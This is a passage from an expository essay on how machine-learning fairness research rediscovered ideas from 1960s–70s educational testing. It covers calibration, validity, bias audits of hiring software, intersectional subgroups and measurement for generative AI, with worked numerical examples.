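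If a model is calibrated, the average predicted probability in each group equals the group's base rate. Cheng's error about calibration is to replace the average prediction with the share selected, which is a different quantity. Suppose a model correctly gives everyone in Group 1 a 60% chance of success and everyone in Group 2 a 40% chance. The model is perfectly calibrated, but an employer with a cutoff of 50% would hire all of Group 1 and none of Group 2. Thorndike's ratio, the share selected divided by the base rate, would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, in Group 1 and 0 in Group 2. In addition, Thorndike's rule requires only that this ratio be the same in every group, not that the share selected equal the base rate.

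Two of Hutchinson and Mitchell's errors are slips that their paper corrects. They print the wrong name, "sufficiency", next to the right formula, but a later table gives the right name. The same table correctly shows no modern match for Thorndike's equation. The error about test questions is more serious, because it treats an outcome such as college grades as if it were ability. They report that Hunter and Schmidt found this same mistake in Darlington's work. Among students with the same grades, those from a group with lower average ability will usually have somewhat lower ability, so a fair question would look biased against them.

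Less than three years after the special issue, Lewis had already misattributed two of the rules, crediting Cole's to Darlington and Linn's to Einhorn and Bass. Her references include neither Cole's original paper nor Linn's. *Beyond "Fairness"* shows how such errors can spread in a later generation. It cites Hutchinson and Mitchell for its description of testing methods, but their paper contains many definitions that compare people with the same score or the same outcome.

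Cheng misreads Hutchinson and Mitchell as concluding that test fairness and machine-learning fairness "trivially map on" to each other. They wrote this only of "many of the underlying ideas". They also discuss differential item functioning (DIF), which applies the principle of measurement invariance to single questions, and call the lack of an equivalent in machine learning a gap, though Cheng complains that they missed measurement invariance altogether. Cheng is right that they leave out the rest of what testing specialists now mean by fairness, including checking that a test measures what it should and giving disabled people extra time.

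## Did rediscovery mean that lessons were ignored?

Most of the computer scientists who founded algorithmic fairness did not cite the testing literature, so they had little chance to misread it. Dwork and colleagues listed 22 references in 2011, including John Rawls on justice, but none about testing. Hardt and colleagues listed 15 in 2016, none about testing and none older than 2007. They reintroduced Cole's equal opportunity rule under almost the same name, with no sign that they knew of it. Kleinberg and colleagues used COMPAS, online advertising and medical diagnosis to introduce their theorem, and mentioned school admissions only in passing.

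Chouldechova's paper is the exception. The abstract of its first version, from October 2016, describes "a fairness criterion originating in the field of educational and psychological testing", which the text calls "test fairness". But that version's 16 references do not include Cleary, Thorndike or Cole. Chouldechova had come across the idea in the work of Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, two specialists in criminal risk assessment.

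### The route through criminal justice

In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to plan how they supervise people after conviction. They checked it with the testing profession's standard method, which descends from Cleary's. The analyst predicts rearrest from the score, then adds group and the product of the two:

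predicted outcome = a + bR + cA + d(R × A)

If c is zero, the lines for the two groups have the same height, and if d is zero, they have the same slope. For a yes-or-no outcome such as arrest, the left side is the logarithm of the odds. With data on about 35,000 offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score meant nearly the same chance of arrest for Black and white people. They considered separately whether Black offenders' higher average scores would lead to harsher treatment. In a later paper with John Monahan, they found that the tool did not predict equally well for men and women.

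Lowenkamp was also one of three researchers who argued, in a reply to ProPublica, that COMPAS had no predictive bias by race. One side in the dispute that started the machine-learning fairness debate was therefore using a method from the earlier debate over test fairness.

The connection to testing soon became harder to see. In the February 2017 version of her paper, Chouldechova renamed the criterion "calibration" and cut the discussion of testing to two sentences. Computer scientists also learned some results of the testing disputes, such as the four-fifths rule, through employment law, without the arguments behind them. In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell's history gave them an easy way to find the original papers, and Smola and Smola cite it in their 2026 paper.

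### Work that the old papers could have saved

The first version of Chouldechova's paper contained a mistake that the testing literature could have prevented. She wrote that if a score means the same thing in both groups, people above any cutoff must succeed at the same rate in both. This confuses Einhorn and Bass's rule, which concerns people at the cutoff, with Linn's, which concerns everyone above it. Petersen and Novick had noticed in 1976 that Linn mistakenly credited his rule to Einhorn and Bass. Chouldechova corrected her error within four months, so it did little harm.

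Computer scientists also had to rediscover that calibration allows blatant discrimination. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagined an official who detains anyone with more than a 30% risk of reoffending. In the example, 20% of defendants of each race reoffend. The official uses Black defendants' records to give them risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the official detains only Black defendants.

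Cole's case C, where the exam predicts little about minority applicants, depends on the same fact. Scores that predict little can help or hurt a group, depending on which side of the cutoff its average falls.

### When machine learning learned each lesson

A more serious charge is that machine-learning researchers missed warnings that testing researchers had already given. The table shows roughly when researchers or courts in each field stated five of these warnings.

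| Warning | Testing | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion may itself be biased | 1950 | 2016 |
| A definition of fairness contains value judgments | 1971 | 2016 |
| Judge how people use a score as well as the score | 1971 | 2016 |
| Prove that a test works before auditing it for bias | 1971, in employment law | 2022 |
| Expect resistance from courts and the public | 1979 | 2017 |

Three of the five lessons appeared in machine learning in the same year as the field's best-known definitions of fairness. Hardt and colleagues warned in their conclusion that the recorded outcome, or criterion, "might in itself be unreliable or biased". A year later, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues pointed out that heavier policing of minority neighborhoods could make white defendants look safer than they were. They thought this mattered less for violent crime, because Skeem and Lowenkamp had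 noted that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matches that of the offenders victims describe.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel named the problem "label bias" and said it had no easy solution. Jacobs and Wallach drew on measurement theory in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) and cited critiques of a statistical system for rating American teachers by their students' test scores. So machine-learning researchers had the warning from the start, but took about three years to connect it with the study of measurement.

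Chouldechova stated two of the other warnings in October 2016, writing that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that an unbiased instrument can still have a disparate impact "depending on how and where it is used". For instance, a high PCRA score may lead to extra help, while a high score at sentencing may lead to a longer prison term.

Some of the best evidence about how risk scores are used came later, from Kentucky. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) cites Megan Stevenson's finding that the scores there helped white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to them more. Within any one county, the two races benefited about equally, so nobody could have predicted the overall gap by studying the scores alone. Suppose two counties have 100 defendants each. The scores raise the release rate by 10 points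 in the first county, where 90 defendants are white, and by 2 points in the second, where 50 are. Overall, the release rate rises by about 7 points for white defendants and 3 for Black ones.

Stating values openly is harder than it seemed in the 1970s. Darlington wanted institutions to choose k before selecting anyone, and Su wanted a committee to agree on utilities. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and find out what they prefer only by choosing between particular policies. On this view, a college should show its committee several lists of admitted students, as Cole's tables almost did, instead of asking it what a minority student's success is worth.

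Value judgments can also enter a system without anyone announcing them. Narayanan says that when organ transplant programs began using algorithms, they came, with little public debate, to favor saving the most lives or years of life over other ideas of who deserves an organ.

Machine-learning researchers were slightly late in warning that fairness methods would meet resistance. In 2017, Solon Barocas said in a talk that many of these methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet opposition once people noticed. The same year, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues noted that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to cutoffs that differ by race. Researchers who knew the history of the General Aptitude Test Battery would have expected this resistance, since Congress had banned such cutoffs in hiring 26 years earlier.

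### Bias audits without proof that the tools work

The lesson about validity is the one most likely to have been lost. After *Griggs*, an American employer whose test excluded far more Black applicants than white ones had to show that the test was related to the job. Companies that sell hiring software now advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. He cites 2022 work by Raji and colleagues on AI products that do not work as advertised.

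There is reason to doubt that these hiring products work. Some score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Others use artificial intelligence to assess recorded video interviews. German journalists tested one of these, Retorio, and found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

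A bias audit cannot reveal that a tool is useless. If software picks 10% of each group at random, the selection rates match, so the impact ratio is 100%. The true and false positive rates also match, because each is 10% in both groups. Only the share of selected people who succeed could differ, and only if the groups had different base rates.

Narayanan thinks such a tool does harm even if it treats every group alike, because it makes people perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use these tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them. Comparing groups within one hiring process will not reveal this.

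Overall, he judges the movement for algorithmic fairness "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He co-wrote the field's textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and calls writing it a lesson in disillusionment. He credits the movement with some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. But he finds few cases in which removing a statistical disparity was an adequate remedy. In the Netherlands, the government resigned in 2021 after officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. The accused had no proper chance to appeal, and equal error rates would not have given them one.

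This is an insider's judgment based on examples, and it may be too harsh. Nobody has counted the harms that fairness research prevented, and a company that fixes a model before release seldom makes the news. Narayanan also admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

It is even less clear that reading the 1970s papers would have helped. Narayanan suspects that many employers do not care whether the software works, because ordinary interviews predict performance poorly too, and the software saves money and offers a legal defense. Such employers would not have behaved differently if computer scientists had cited Cleary. New York City's law on hiring software could have required evidence of validity, but it required only a comparison of selection rates. Testing specialists had always known about validity, and Cole and Zieky still faulted them for doing too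 little about the misuse of tests.

### What there was to inherit, and what machine learning added

A computer scientist who read the whole testing literature in 2011 would have found a dozen definitions of fairness, a proof that they conflict, and no agreement about what to do next. Reading it would have saved some time, since computer scientists took five years to get from Dwork's paper to Kleinberg's theorem, as long as testing researchers had taken to get from Cleary's definition to Darlington's proof. But computer scientists would still have faced the same choice as Petersen and Novick, Hunter and Schmidt, and Cole, who all made different choices.

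Machine learning also produced methods that the testing researchers lacked. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust any existing score to satisfy separation or equality of opportunity with the smallest possible loss, as the decision-maker defines it. The adjustment needs only summary data for each group, so nobody has to rebuild the model.

They tried it on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding a serious default. The table gives the lender's profit under each rule, as a share of the most it could earn with a separate cutoff for each race.

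| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Separation costs the lender much more than equality of opportunity because its decisions about every group must be as inaccurate as those about the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. American lenders may not set cutoffs by race, so the figures are estimates of what each principle would cost, not advice to banks. Hardt and his co-authors liked equality of opportunity partly because the lender would pay for its own bad predictions and so have a reason to improve them. Cole had likewise thought that capable applicants could blame an institution for failing to find a good predictor.

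Machine-learning research has also advanced by considering people who belong to several groups at once. Testing researchers in the 1960s and 1970s usually compared two races and, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, seldom considered gender.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 20 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 20 | 60 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

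The company hires 40% of each race and 40% of each sex, but only 20% of Black women. In 2018 Kearns and colleagues called this *fairness gerrymandering*. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 overlapping subgroups. The algorithm Kearns and colleagues proposed repeatedly searches for the subgroup that fares worst, giving more weight to larger ones, and retrains the model to treat it better. Cleary had trouble finding enough Black students for a single comparison, so she could not have used such a method.

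Machine-learning researchers also worked out how a fairness rule later affects people. In the lending model of Liu, Dean and colleagues, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. Suppose a group of 100 consists of 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with 70%, 20 with 60% and 40 with 40%. The bank lends to the safest people first.

| Loans made | Average change in the group's score |
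|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | +9 |
| 100 | −15 |

If the bank lends only where it expects a profit, it makes 20 loans. A parity rule that raises the number to 40 helps the group. One that raises it to 60 leaves the group worse off than under the profit-seeking policy, and one that raises it to 100 lowers the average score. Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equality of opportunity can cause such a decline where a bank that sought only profit would not. The Association of Black Psychologists had recognized in the 1960s that a decision can shape later results, and it objected to tests that put children in inferior classes. But it had no model to estimate the size of the effect or show when it would reverse.

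Some of the old lessons do not carry over. A test maker can replace a biased question with another on the same subject, but a bank has no such replacement for income. The ban on adjusting scores by sex in hiring is also a poor guide for criminal justice, where women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that this is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for women.

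### Borrowing in both directions

Researchers who study generative AI (systems that write text or make images) have started to borrow more deliberately from measurement theory. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) complain in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that developers release fairness benchmarks without first deciding what the benchmarks should measure. Some widely used benchmarks contain typos and missing words, or compare groups that are not comparable. Systems that detect toxic language have flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other speech because they did not account for differences in dialect.

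Following earlier work, Truong and colleagues divide measurement into four steps, which we can apply to a chatbot that writes job references. The evaluator first chooses a broad concern, such as unfairness to women. The second step is to define fairness exactly, for instance as equally strong letters for people with equally good records. The evaluator then decides how to score a letter's strength, and finally runs the test on many pairs of records that differ only in the name. Truong and colleagues think developers often skip the definition. A developer who only counted insults would find none in the letters and might call the chatbot fair, even if it described men as brilliant and equally qualified women as pleasant.

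Their own definition has three parts: the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that justify a difference and the factors that do not. Call the justifying factors d. The system is fair if

P₁(benefit given d) = P₂(benefit given d)

for any two groups that differ only in factors that do not justify a difference. This has the same form as measurement invariance, with the benefit in place of the score and d in place of ability. It also has the same weakness as Kilbertus's resolving variables, since someone has to decide what belongs in d. Truong and colleagues leave that choice to people who know the setting and those whom the system affects.

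Psychometricians, who specialize in psychological measurement, now hope to learn from machine learning in turn. Suk supports Cheng's proposal to trace bias through every stage of a test, from writing the questions to making the final decision, much as machine-learning researchers trace it from data to model to decision. Suk would also borrow causal reasoning, and points to methods for choosing the best treatment for each person.

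Testing has its own tradition of treating people individually. Computerized adaptive tests give each person harder or easier questions depending on their earlier answers, and some researchers now want to adapt the topic, format and language as well. Suk warns that this may not narrow gaps between groups. Suppose a school has one tutoring place, and its software predicts that tutoring would raise a strong student's score by 8 points and a weak student's by 5. Software that maximizes the average score will give the place to the strong student and widen the gap. If the school wants a smaller gap, it has to make that part of the software's goal and decide how much average improvement it would give up.
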